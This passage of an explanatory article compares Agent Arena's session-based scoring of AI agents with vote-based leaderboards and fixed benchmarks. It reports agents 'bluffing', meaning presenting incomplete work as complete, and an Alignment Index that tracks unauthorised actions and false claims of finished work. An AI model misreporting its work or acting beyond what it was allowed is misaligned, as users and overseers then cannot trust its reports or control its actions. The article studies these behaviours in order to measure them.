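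If three models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of sessions, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Arena averages the effects across the five signals and calls the result "net improvement". In mid-November, Fable 5.2 led with 27.4%, and Opus 5.5 was second with 19.1%.

This method avoids several problems with battles. Random assignment means that users with difficult tasks are as likely to get one model as another. There are no opponents, so an unequal mix of opponents can't distort the scores. Extra sessions mainly make a model's estimate more precise. The samples are also large, and Arena (2026) had recorded 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models by 13 August.

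But Agent Arena doesn't measure capability independently of preference. The first three signals depend on what users say or accept, and only the last two come from the computer the agent is working on. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may well mark the task as a success. A model's results can also differ from one signal to another. IT之家 reported that Tencent's Hy4 called nonexistent tools less often than any of the top ten models, but it ranked only 21st overall.

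Arena has already had to redefine two of the signals. The original score for responding to corrections counted only the turns after a user had pointed out a mistake, so a model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would have scored better than one that made a single mistake and didn't fix it. Since 30 September, Arena has also given credit for getting things right the first time. In October it changed the signal for failed commands for a similar reason, because a model that never caused an error had received no credit. Many models' scores shifted. That month Arena also launched an "Alignment Index", which covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and claims to have finished work that the agent hasn't done.

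### The case for votes

LMSYS argued in 2024 that fixed tests can't capture open-ended conversation, that their questions can leak into training data, and that many complex tasks have no single right answer. Continuously collecting users' own questions avoids much of this.

A fixed test may not measure the model it names. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's safeguards blocked some prompts from reaching Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those prompts instead, and evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had done each task. Developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal. An evaluator could count the refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try the question, so two evaluators could give the same model different scores on the same test.

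Tests also often run models in ways that few people would. At the setting that came first on Artificial Analysis' index, Fable 5.2 took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task. Someone who wants help with a letter may reasonably care more about which answer other people preferred than about test scores. Arena's voters aren't a perfect guide to that person's tastes, because LMSYS expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. But they ask their own questions and judge the answers they get, which makes their votes more relevant to everyday use than a score on problems most users will never face.
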